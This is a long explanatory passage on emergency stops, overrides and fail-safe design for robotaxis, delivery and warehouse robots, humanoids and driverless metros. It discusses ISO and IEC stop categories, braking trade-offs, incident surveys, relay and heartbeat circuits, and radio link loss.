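# Manual override and emergency shutdown for autonomous vehicles and robots when no operator is present

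## Who can stop a driverless machine, and what an override is

A driverless machine is a vehicle or robot that works with nobody at its controls, such as a robotaxi, a delivery robot that travels along pavements, or a mobile robot that moves goods around a warehouse. Sometimes a person has to step in because the machine is about to hurt somebody, has stopped in a bad place, or has someone shut inside it. An override is any means by which that person makes the machine do something other than what its control system would have done next. With no operator present to do this, the job falls to whoever is there or to an employee who may be in another city.

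### The red button and the person it assumes

Most people picture an override as an emergency stop button, red and mushroom-headed on a yellow background. *Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must work at all times and take priority over every other function. Once the button is pressed, the machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

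ISO also requires the designer to ensure that nobody has to weigh the effects of an emergency stop before pressing the button. This is easy to meet on a factory lathe. It is harder for a car doing 50 km/h with a lorry close behind, because a hard stop could cause an injury, and ISO forbids stops that create additional hazards. The designer therefore has to consider in advance the risks that an experienced driver would have weighed on the spot.

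Stop buttons on machines were never meant only for the operator. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition and now superseded, required a stop device at each operator control station and wherever else a stop might be necessary, placed for easy use by "the operator and others who may need to operate them". Those others were presumably workmates who walked past the button every day. A diagram in the same edition shows the stopping sequence beginning when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. Removing the trained person can leave the button, wiring and brakes unchanged, but it removes someone who was watching, could tell odd behaviour from normal, knew where the button was and had no doubt about being allowed to press it.

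According to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, an escalator can run without an operator because the hazard is plain, recognising it takes no expertise, and pressing the stop button requires no permission and is generally safe. A stranger has much less information for deciding whether to stop a robotaxi in traffic. Perez, a law professor, argues that a means of stopping is an institutional practice as well as a device, and asks who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

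His own data suggest that for physical machines the lack of a stopping device is still the bigger problem. He used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213, of which roughly 80% were coded as having no stop. In cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, the technical capacity to stop was usually missing, and the legal authority much less often. The incidents cover AI harms of every kind and no human did the main coding, so this is only rough evidence for vehicles and robots.

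### Stopping, releasing and moving

Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one passenger turns at night into a street where a water main has burst. The water is ankle-deep at the corner and far deeper under a railway bridge 20 metres on, but the software classifies all of it as wet road. At 8 km/h, or 2.2 metres per second, the car will reach the deep water in nine seconds.

People use the word "override" for several different tasks. Suppose a driverless car is carrying a passenger along a street that is flooding from a broken water main. Somebody has to stop the car and then get the passenger out of the rising water, though the doors may depend on electrics that are getting wet. Somebody also has to move the empty car, because it blocks the crew that has come to shut off the main. A machine can handle one of these tasks well and the others badly.

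The tasks also conflict, mostly over electrical power. Cutting power reliably keeps a motor from turning, but the same power may work the door latches and release the brakes. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which the robotaxi company wrote for police and fire crews, says that without the ordinary 12-volt supply in its Jaguar cars, nobody can shift out of Park or release the parking brake, and the latch on the rear luggage compartment stops working. ISO addresses part of this conflict by requiring that an emergency stop not impair the release of trapped people.

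A stopped machine may start again. Immobilising it, which means making sure it cannot move off by itself, requires a further measure, and ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. Waymo tells crews that its car will not drive itself while a door is open, but still asks them to chock the wheels because any vehicle can roll.

Some interventions are milder than all of these. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) separates the emergency stop, which ends the process, from interventions after which the automation resumes. In one example, a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of small children has gone by. In another, she parks the car herself. Both examples assume a person who understands the system well enough to hand control back, which is a fairer assumption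 about a car's owner than about a passer-by.

### Who is there to do it

The passenger in the flooded street can see the water at the windows and reach the door handle, the screen and any stop button inside, but she cannot see under the car and has little idea what it will do next. She may also be a child, asleep or blind.

A bystander on the pavement may have the best view. They can see how deep the water is under the bridge, and in other accidents they might see a person behind the rear wheels. But they can touch only the outside of the car, the doors may be locked, and they have no connection with the company that runs it. Unless the maker has put a control on the outside, about all they can do is stand in the way, which is unreasonable to ask of a stranger at night. Herrmann describes a driver who stands between a self-parking car and a tree so that the sensors register an obstacle and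 the car turns sooner. He calls this brave and adds that it would help if the system recognised it as a human intervention.

First responders, meaning the police, fire or ambulance personnel who arrive first at an emergency, have tools, legal authority and experience of acting in danger. But they arrive minutes later, often when the car has already stopped, and may never have encountered the model before. Familiar controls may not work as they expect. While a Waymo car is in autonomous mode, its gear selector and parking brake do not respond, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off. Pressing one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel calls the company's staff, who must authorise manual mode before a person at the scene can control the vehicle. They may ask the caller for proof of identity first. This makes it harder for a thief to drive off in an empty taxi, but it also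 means a firefighter must wait on a phone call before driving the car out of the way.

Remote staff can tell what state the car's systems are in and whether it has a trip to finish, which nobody in the street can. At Waymo, a remote assistance team supports the cars and reports any encounter with emergency crews, an event response team talks to the crews and confirms that the car will stay stopped, and roadside staff travel to the scene and move the vehicle. The company can also remotely unlock doors, lower windows and speak to passengers through the car's loudspeakers. All of this depends on a working radio link and on somebody being free to answer.

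A person elsewhere can help a driverless car in two ways. In remote assistance, they advise or authorise the car, for instance by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry, and its own system does the driving. In remote driving, they steer, brake and accelerate in real time over a data link. A remote assistant can do little if the driving system has failed, because that system has to carry out the advice. A remote driver may still be able to move the car, provided that its steering and brakes respond and the link is fast and steady enough.

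The table shows which tasks each person can do on a typical robotaxi or mobile robot, though individual machines differ.

| | Passenger | Bystander | First responder | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Presses a stop control inside, if there is one | Needs a control on the outside, or has to stand in the way | Arrives late; can keep a halted car from driving off | Send a stop command, if they notice in time and the link works |
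| Get a person out | Opens the door, or uses a manual release (a mechanical opener that needs no power) | Tries the outside handle and calls for help | Opens the door or breaks a window | Unlock the doors and talk to the passenger |
| Move the machine | Usually cannot | May be able to push a small robot | Drives it in manual mode, tows it or drags it clear | Advise the car, authorise manual mode or send a driver |

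Nine seconds is too short for most of the options in the top row. Waymo asks emergency crews who call its hotline for their name and agency, the vehicle's number, its licence plate and any location they have. That works for a stationary car, but nobody could give all those details before the taxi reaches the bridge, so even a well-staffed phone line can't serve as an emergency stop. In the flooded street, only the passenger, a remote employee who happens to be looking at the right screen, or the car itself could stop the taxi in time.

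### How a machine stops

Machines can stop in more than one way, and engineers sort the ways into stop categories. These come from IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, usually cited as IEC 60204-1. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a trade-press article in which suppliers' engineers answer a reader's question, gives the definitions with examples:

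- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, and the machine coasts or drops to a halt in its own time. Pulling the plug is the simplest example.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, as in an ordinary pause in production.

An emergency stop may be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. The maker chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motors powered after the halt, so they can move again without any further step. Category 0 is not always the safer choice. One engineer gives the example of a heavy spinning drum, which stays dangerous for a long time after the power is cut but stops sooner if it is braked first. A legged robot may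 fall over if its power is cut immediately.

Engineers aim for the safe state, the condition in which the machine poses the least risk after a fault or a stop command. For a stamping press, that nearly always means standing still with the power off. For a car, it depends on location, since a halt that is harmless in a parking bay could kill people on a level crossing. Perez points out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but does not specify what counts as one.

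SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, drives without a human driver within set limits such as a mapped district or certain weather. It must also handle its own failures without relying on anyone on board to take over. Waymo similarly says that its cars run driverless only inside specific mapped areas and can make a safe stop without human help.

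The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless vehicle brings itself to when it cannot or should not finish its trip. The vehicle might park at the kerb, or it may have to stop in a traffic lane if it can manage nothing better. The condition concerns the risk of a crash, so a taxi stopped in a flood can satisfy it even with a frightened passenger inside.

A pull-over button is therefore different from an emergency stop. It sends a request to the automated driving system, which then chooses where and when to stop. This is usually what the passenger should want, because the system can take account of the traffic behind. But if the driving system itself is faulty, the request may not work. An emergency stop in ISO's sense must take priority over the driving system.

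### Why the stop is only a supplement

ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary protective measure and forbids designers to use it in place of other safeguards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also legally requires the stop to be a backup. According to Control Design, an emergency stop does not prevent exposure to the hazard. A fence around a robot arm protects people who have not noticed the danger, whereas an emergency stop works only after somebody has seen the danger, understood it and reached the control.

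The flooded street shows how little time that leaves. If the passenger takes three seconds to realise that something is wrong and three more to find the button, the car travels a little over 13 metres before she presses it. It needs about one more metre to brake, so it stops some six metres short of the deep water. At 30 km/h it would have covered the full 20 metres in 2.4 seconds, before she had noticed anything. A better button would not prevent that, but a lower speed in doubtful conditions would, as would sensors that can recognise standing water or an instruction from the company to keep its cars out of the district.

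These calculations assume an alert passenger, and untrained people will often be slower than a trained operator. Removing the operator therefore weakens the backup, so the machine has to rely more on its own protection. The button is still worth fitting in the taxi. At 8 km/h, a passenger who presses it keeps the car out of the deep water when another safeguard has failed, which is the kind of case for which ISO described the emergency stop as a backup in 1996. The taxi is therefore a poor fit for the European Union's exemption, which covers machinery on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

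## Deciding what the machine should do when told to stop

Stopping at walking pace on an empty street is simple, because the machine only has to stand still. For a vehicle at motorway speed or in a tunnel, or a robot on two legs, "stop" can mean several things, and the designer has to choose one in advance. A machine can offer more than one kind of stop, as Tesla's Cybercab does with its two, but the designer must then decide which control triggers each.

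| What the machine does | What speaks for it | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its power at once | Works without software, sensors or a map | A fast vehicle rolls on, an arm sags under its load, a legged robot falls |
| Brakes hard in its lane | Stops in the shortest distance | Traffic is close behind, passengers are standing, the load is tall |
| Brakes gently in its lane | Gives drivers behind time to react | The danger is close ahead |
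| Pulls over | Clears the lane | Steering or sensors are faulty, or somebody is under the vehicle |
| Continues to a safer place | Takes people where they can get out and crews can reach them | Every further metre adds danger, as with failing brakes |
| Lowers its body to the ground | Removes the height it could fall from | The motors have failed, or somebody is underneath |

Cutting the power does not stop a car quickly. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that loses only its drive power slows by perhaps 0.2 m/s every second through air drag and tyre friction, so it rolls for about a kilometre and a half. The practical choice is between braking in the lane and driving on to a better place to stop.

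### Braking in the lane or driving on

A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. From 25 m/s, braking at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road, takes about 39 m and 3 seconds. Braking at 3 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop, takes about 104 m and 8 seconds. If somebody is lying in the road 60 m ahead, the car has to brake hard, because at the gentler rate it would still be doing about 16 m/s when it reached them.

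Hard braking moves some of the risk to the car behind. Suppose that car follows one second back, a gap of 25 m at 90 km/h, and its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the driverless car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind would have to brake at almost 12 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than ordinary tyres allow. If that driver also brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide at a closing speed of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. If the driverless car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind needs to brake at only about 3.4 m/s².

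This suggests that a stop button should brake gently unless the car's sensors detect something close ahead. But people may press the button precisely because the sensors have missed something, like the passenger who can see that the water under the bridge is deep. The car can at least check whether the road behind it is empty. If it is, braking hard adds little risk, and the passenger may have seen a danger that the sensors missed.

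A 10% downhill gradient reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s², which lengthens the gentle stop from 104 m to about 156 m but the hard stop only from 39 m to 45 m. A tall load limits how hard the machine can brake. For example, a crate 0.6 m long with its centre of mass 1 m above a warehouse robot's deck starts to tip at about 2.9 m/s² (gravity times half the length, divided by the height), provided it doesn't slide first. Standing passengers in a driverless bus can topple in much the same way.

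A car that has stopped in its lane is at risk for as long as it stands there. A driver who comes round a bend at 25 m/s, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 77 m to stop, so they will hit a car standing 60 m past the bend.

Suppose a car could reach a lay-by 300 m ahead in 12 seconds, while a recovery crew would need 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, to clear the car from the lane. If the lay-by is safe, and leaving aside the risk of braking, driving on is the better choice unless a second of driving is more than 100 times as dangerous as a second of standing in the lane. Driving is very unlikely to be that dangerous if the problem is that a passenger feels ill, but it may well be if the car has lost its steering or has just failed to detect a pedestrian, in which case the car should stop where it is.

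A car with a fire aboard should usually stop at once, because its passengers can get out within seconds. In a road tunnel, where smoke collects, it may be better to drive out first if the exit is close and the car still runs.

### Stopped cars in other people's way

A car that stops in its lane can also harm people who are not involved in a collision. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed incidents of this kind. They criticise the usual fallback for reaching a minimal risk condition, in which an uncertain driving system slows the car, pulls over, stops and turns on the hazard lights. They accept that this lowers the immediate risk of a crash, but object that it relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, which an ambulance crew in a hurry may not be able to do.

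The researchers list 11 incidents dated 2022 to 2026, drawn from seven sources. Most of these are local news reports and documents from San Francisco's city agencies, but five of the incidents come from one 2024 hearing of the California State Assembly's transportation committee. For each incident, the researchers suggest an improvement and judge whether the failure lay in perception (what the car detected), planning (what it chose to do) or control (how it carried that out). They often name two of these.

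The clearest cases involve emergency crews. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it away by hand. In 2025, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not move, much like the many driverless vehicles in the Wuhan stoppage.

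Pulling over does not always solve the problem. During a storm in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as their makers intended but still partly blocked traffic, one of them near a ramp. From these cases, designers can list places where a car should not stop if it can avoid it, including fire station exits, ramps, tram tracks and narrow streets with no way round.

Four of the 11 incidents, though, involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away. In one, a vehicle rolled forward after a police officer had stopped it. In another, a vehicle drove away from police, and in a third, vehicles drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. In the fourth, a car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. The paper's main text seems to describe this event as a sudden stop that did more harm, but the car was moving when it dragged the pedestrian.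 The case is better evidence against pulling over before someone has checked what is under the car.

Tandon and colleagues propose that driverless cars should learn to recognise people with authority over traffic and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. They cite a system that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or a blocked view might make it fail. They also propose that, before acting on an instruction, a car should estimate how likely it is that it has read the instruction correctly and that the person giving it has the authority to do so. Other proposals are live digital data on roadworks and better remote assistance or remote driving, so that police officers have less to do. Nobody has shown that any of these would have prevented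 the incidents on the list.

The evidence is also thin. Tandon and colleagues don't say how they searched for cases or decided which to exclude. They admit that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently, yet they describe it as an attempt at a representative sample. It can't be representative, because a blocked ambulance makes the news, whereas a stop that prevented a crash usually goes unreported. Some of the sources also had a stake in the matter. The North Beach case, for example, comes from San Francisco's application to reopen the decision that let the robotaxi company Cruise expand. The survey is good evidence that stopped cars can obstruct emergency crews, but not of how often they do so or whether another fallback would have hurt fewer people.

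### Why a driverless train keeps going

Metro operators face the same choice in a harsher place, since a train that stops between stations may leave hundreds of people in a tunnel. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), Britain's rail regulator sets out what an alarm should do on a passenger train with no staff aboard. It depends on where the train is:

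- If the train is standing at a platform, it stays there until controllers release it.
- If it is leaving and any part of it is still in the platform, it stops, even if it comes to rest outside the station.
- If it is between stations, the alarm does not stop it. Controllers get an immediate alert with pictures from the nearest camera, and they direct the train to the next suitable point or station, where emergency crews can reach it.

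The European Committee for Standardization's *Railway applications* (2020), which covers metros and trams with or without drivers, similarly requires a passenger alarm that can stop the train under the operator's rules. But the alarm should also let the train continue if certain conditions are met, or stop somewhere safe. The signal must reach the driver within two seconds of a passenger operating the alarm, and if there is a link to the control centre, the train must start sending the message there within the same time. The part that requests braking must fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and a driverless line may need a stricter limit.

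Fire is the main reason to keep running rather than stop immediately. According to CFPA Europe's *Unique safety system protects passengers in the Copenhagen underground* (2015), Copenhagen's metro planners followed an American fire standard under which passengers must be able to reach safety within six minutes. A burning train therefore continues to a station if it can. If it has to stop in the tunnel, large fans blow the smoke away and passengers leave along a lit walkway. On the original lines, they never have to walk more than 600 m. On the City Circle Line, which was still under construction at the time, the planners accepted up to 1,200 m in some situations and added sprinklers to the trains. Walking 1,200 m at a crowd's pace of about 1 m/s takes 20 minutes, while a train at 15 m/s covers the same distance in 80 seconds.

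Siemens, which makes automatic train control systems, describes stations without platform doors where an alarm sounds if a person or a large object falls onto the track. The approaching train either brakes at once or continues to the start of the platform, depending on how far away it is.

The Office of Rail and Road wants an unattended train to make an emergency stop if somebody forces a door open beyond set limits. Passengers might be on the track, so the danger of moving outweighs the benefit of reaching a station. The electrical supply must be discharged, and controllers must get an alert so that they or the system can stop other trains nearby. The train may not restart until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

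Metros also show how an unnecessary stop can create a second emergency. STRMTG, the French regulator of guided transport, counts about 40 evacuations between stations a year over the past decade in its *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), and the number is rising. Some involved several thousand people at once. STRMTG reports that automatic control systems often fall back on stopping trains in the tunnel. People then wait in a hot, crowded carriage, and someone who panics or feels faint pulls the handle that unlocks the doors. STRMTG treats the evacuation as irreversible from that point.

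The regulator advises passengers to be patient, leave the handle alone and press the call button if there is real danger. Transport for NSW's *Safety when travelling by metro and train* similarly tells people on Sydney's driverless metro to stay aboard and follow instructions, and to use the emergency door releases only if they must get out immediately. But passengers who raise the alarm and feel no change in the train's speed may assume that it did not work and try to open the doors. The Office of Rail and Road therefore requires a two-way voice link in every carriage, and the train must alert the control centre if the link fails.

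Unlike a metro train, a robotaxi has no track of its own, no station every kilometre and no controller who can stop the traffic behind it. Its maker can still copy the metro by making the same button do different things in different places. If a passenger presses it on a level crossing or in a tunnel, the car could carry on to the far side and tell the passenger aloud that it is doing so.

A robotaxi that waits for a remote employee's judgement also needs a default for when nobody answers, similar to the one for mainline trains with a driver. The train standard described by BSI, the British standards body, lets the driver keep the train moving or choose where to stop, but the train stops by itself if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

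### A robot that falls when its power goes

A two-legged robot, unlike a parked car, needs power to stay upright. Its motors keep making small corrections to hold its centre of mass above the small area its feet cover, and they also hold its knees and hips against its weight. When the power goes, its legs fold or it topples over.

A 60 kg humanoid robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases about 470 joules (mass × gravity × height, or 60 × 9.81 × 0.8), as much as a 10 kg weight falling nearly 5 m. The floor and the robot's own joints would absorb some of that energy, but a child or an adult underneath could still be seriously injured. An unresisted drop from that height takes 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a person to step aside.

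Four-legged robots are steadier and lower, but they drop too. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, part of the documentation for its robot dog Spot, warns that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop, and encourages programmers to use a command that settles the robot before cutting the power. The red button at the robot's rear, however, cuts power to the motors, according to *E-Stop*, a guide from DroneDeploy, whose software runs on Spot. A bystander has only the button, so the robot may drop while they are standing right next to it.

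People who build and sell humanoids say the problem is unsolved, though they also have products to promote. In Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even the basic "big red button e-stop capability". In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics, claims that a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it, because a walking humanoid can no longer catch itself. His point about falling is physically sound, but his article gives no test results for the layered safety system he recommends instead. Prather, a director at the standards body ASTM International, has less commercial interest in the issue, and he also ranks stability as the first safety concern with humanoids in *The Future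 of Humanoid Standards*.

A controlled descent is the most direct remedy. The robot crouches or kneels under power, and the power goes off once it is down, so this is a category 1 stop. If the 60 kg robot sinks at a steady 0.5 m/s, the descent takes 1.6 seconds and the robot lands with about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy instead of 470. Its motors absorb the rest, at an average of nearly 300 watts. The software, sensors and battery must also keep working for those 1.6 seconds, and if one of them caused the stop, the descent may fail.

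Active damping is simpler because the robot doesn't have to plan a movement. Each motor resists its joint's movement with a torque proportional to how fast the joint is turning, so the legs fold slowly. A related method works even without battery power. If a circuit connects the terminals of a permanent-magnet motor to each other, turning the motor generates a current that opposes the motion. Both methods make the joints give way more slowly, but neither keeps the robot balanced, so it may still tip over sideways.

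The remaining option is to accept that the robot may fall, and to keep people out of its reach. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for one four-legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall also took a metre to stop and then toppled forwards, it would need about 2.7 m of clear floor ahead, plus the length of whatever it was carrying. In Machine Design, Bivans proposes zones that the robot recalculates as it moves, based on its speed, the friction of the floor and the height of its centre of gravity. A fixed zone is simpler and works in a fenced part of a warehouse. Neither kind will keep out a curious child on a pavement, so a robot there needs a way to get to the ground safely.

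Robot arms have a smaller version of the same problem, because gravity pulls on whatever they hold. The emergency stop on Standard Bots' arms slows the arm under control, cuts the power and engages the brakes. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop that leaves the motors powered so the arm does not sag. Brooks recommends it only for less severe errors, and it would not qualify as an emergency stop under the rule against category 2.

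That rule is awkward for a humanoid halfway up a flight of stairs, or one holding a heavy box above somebody's head. It can't lie down safely and would fall if it cut its power, so its least dangerous option is to stand still with its motors on. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that balance actively. Until the rules cover these cases, a designer can avoid the most dangerous ones by keeping such robots off stairs and keeping people out from under their loads.

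## Building a stop that works when the software or the network has failed

Most wheeled machines, unlike a humanoid on the stairs, are safest standing still with the power off. Engineers can bring them to that state even after the main computer has frozen or the radio link has dropped, provided the stop has a path separate from the driving commands. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a robot whose stop failed because the two shared a path. In early tests, the robot drove out of radio range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received.

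### From the button to the brake

An emergency stop button usually has two electrical contacts under its cap, each in its own circuit in case one sticks. Both stay closed while the machine runs. Pressing the button forces them open, which interrupts the current and stops the machine. A broken wire has the same effect. Approved buttons also have positive opening, meaning a rigid part pushes the contacts apart with the force of the hand and does not rely on a spring.

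Two contacts can still fail to stop the machine if their wires chafe and touch, because one stuck contact can then keep both circuits live. According to the manual for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, the ready-made software block for emergency stops does not detect these cross-circuits, so the builder has to add a check. A common method is to send different test pulses down the two wires and look for pulses that come back on the wrong one.

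Both circuits run to a safety relay, which is a small single-purpose device, or to a safety controller, a computer with duplicate processors that check each other. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* requires builders to give the stop priority over all other commands and to have the controller process it in every cycle. If only one circuit opens, the relay stops the machine and blocks a restart until somebody finds the fault.

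The relay then cuts the power to the motor, usually with two contactors (heavy-duty switches) in series. If one welds shut, the other still stops the motor. Each contactor also has a small extra contact that shows whether the main one has opened, so the relay can detect the weld and block the next start. Many motor drives offer safe torque off instead, a circuit that blocks the drive's switching signals so that the motor can't produce torque. The research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) uses safe torque off as an independent second layer behind its software stop, and either a certified radio stop or a switch on the vehicle triggers it.

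Neither method slows the wheels, so the machine also needs a brake that works without power. In a typical design, a spring presses the brake on and an electromagnet holds it off while current flows, so the brake engages if power fails. In *OpenPodcar2*, Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) describe replacing the motor driver in a mobility scooter that they converted into a self-driving vehicle. The scooter's original speed control, unlike such a brake, needed a signal to keep the vehicle still. A mid-range voltage meant standstill and zero volts meant fast reverse, so a lost signal could send the scooter backwards unless extra protection caught the fault.

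A category 1 stop brakes under power before cutting it, and engineers use a timer so that the stop doesn't depend on the software. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², stopping in 0.75 seconds and 0.56 m. The safety relay signals the ordinary motor control to brake and starts a one-second timer. When the timer runs out, the relay cuts the torque and applies the brake, whatever the motor control has done. If the software fails to brake and holds the robot's speed, the robot still stops, but in about 2.1 m rather than 0.56 m.

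### How reliable the path has to be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades a stop path by performance level, from a to e. The grade reflects how often a dangerous failure occurs, meaning one that prevents the stop from working when somebody presses it. At level a, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, and at level e it is one in 10 million.

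The calculation covers whether the path has one channel or two, how long the parts last, what share of dangerous faults the machine detects by itself, and how well the channels resist a cause that would disable both. That last factor can outweigh the others. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a daily test reveals any failure. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail on the same day about once in 40 billion hours. But if one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as water in the housing, both will fail together once in 10 million hours. That is some 4,000 times as often, and slightly too often for level e.

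*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives failure rates for a Siemens reference circuit that reaches level e. The button accounts for about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller and modules for 5, and the two contactors for 1.45. The total of 7.35 means one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 machines running day and night would have one roughly every year and a half. The failure would hurt somebody only if they needed that stop before a test revealed the fault.

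Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for driving software on an ordinary computer, which is another reason the stop shouldn't depend on it. Ding and colleagues at Siemens had this problem with a two-legged robot. Cutting its power with contactors would have made it fall, so their safety controller sends the stop by radio to the robot's standard computer, which commands the balancing software to stand still. They therefore claim no performance level for the complete robot.

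In tests that broke the link in four different ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The balancing software was also working in all 12 trials, so they don't show what happens when that software fails.

### Keeping the machine stopped

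An emergency stop button should stay in once pressed, because a stop that ended when the person let go would be of little use to somebody pinned under a wheel. The second edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO (2006), therefore made this mechanical latching compulsory and required a manual reset. Under the current edition, unlatching the button resets the stop, but the machine does not restart until it receives a separate start command.

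The 2006 edition of the ISO standard, now withdrawn, also allowed a reset only at the place where somebody had triggered the stop, according to an online catalogue's summary. With a driverless machine, the company then has to send someone, which is expensive, or rely on a stranger. But a remote employee can't see under the chassis, where the person who pressed the button may be lying. It is reasonable to have somebody at the scene release the button and to let remote staff give the start command only after checking the cameras and speaking to that person.

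Some designs restart without that second step. Schneider Electric lets the builder choose between an automatic restart and a restart inhibit after somebody releases the button. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), a laboratory production cell resumes work as soon as somebody releases the emergency stop and clears the light barrier. If a worker frees a trapped sleeve and twists the button out, an automatic restart could move the conveyor while the worker's arm is still inside.

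An automatic restart is easier to justify when no person requested the stop. *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026) models factory vehicles that exchange positions by radio to avoid collisions. If one vehicle stops receiving the other's messages, it halts, then restarts once they have arrived at the normal rate for a set period. This avoids the cost of sending someone to reset a vehicle after every lapse, but a bystander may assume the vehicle will stay stopped and step in front of it. A warning sound and a delay of a few seconds before moving would reduce that risk.

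### Stopping by radio

The simplest radio stop sends a message when somebody presses the button. If its battery is flat, pressing the button does nothing, and nobody finds out until they need it. With a heartbeat, the transmitter instead repeats an "all well" signal at fixed intervals, and the machine stops when the signal is absent for too long, so a flat battery or a smashed transmitter also stops the machine.

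Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, built a wireless emergency stop for about €83 in materials to protect people testing a 50 kg tracked rescue robot. The handheld transmitter sends its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio protocols and about nine times a second over a slower long-range one. If nothing arrives over any of them for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts its motor power. In 1,000 switching tests per setting, the average delay was 8 milliseconds in line of sight, 33 through a building wall and 249 over the long-range radio alone. When only the long-range radio is working, two lost messages in a row stop the robot.

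The radio stop still depends on an onboard microcontroller to detect the loss of signal. If the microcontroller froze with the motors enabled, they would stay enabled even if the transmitter's battery went flat. Fabian and colleagues covered this fault with buttons on the robot's arm, wired to cut the motors without the microcontroller.

The machine can also use heartbeats internally. In the *ZeloS* vehicle, the main computer stops all the drive modules if expected messages from one of them fail to arrive, and each drive module stops on its own if commands from the main computer stop arriving. The robot in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* kept running its last command, which a motor controller with such a timeout would have prevented.

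The designer must choose how long the robot can go without a heartbeat before it stops. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and receives a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds. If it stops after three missed heartbeats, it travels at full speed for 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 seconds, which is 0.375 m. Braking adds 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.5625 m, for a total of about 0.94 m. When the link is working, pressing the button sends a stop message immediately, and the robot stops in about 0.71 m.

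If the link loses 1% of heartbeats at random, each independently of the last, the chance that any three in a row go missing is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 20 heartbeats a second, that means a needless stop about every 14 hours. This is tolerable for one robot with an attendant, but in a warehouse with 100 robots, one would stop about every eight minutes. On these figures, waiting for five misses is clearly better, because it adds only 0.1 seconds and 15 cm of travel and reduces the chance to one in 10 billion, or one needless stop per robot in about 16 years.

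### When losses come in bursts

The calculation fails because radio losses are often not independent. A robot that drives behind a steel rack loses many messages in a row. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a study of remote surgery, bursts of loss on 4G and 5G networks can last hundreds of milliseconds when the signal fades, the network is congested or the device switches masts.

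The simple Gilbert-Elliott model describes this effect. The link alternates between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none does. If p is the chance per message that a good link turns bad, and r is the chance that a bad link turns good, the share of lost messages is p/(p + r) and the average burst of losses lasts 1/r messages. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) uses r = 35% for a phone at the edge of a mobile cell and calculates that p = 0.3535% then gives an average loss of 1%.

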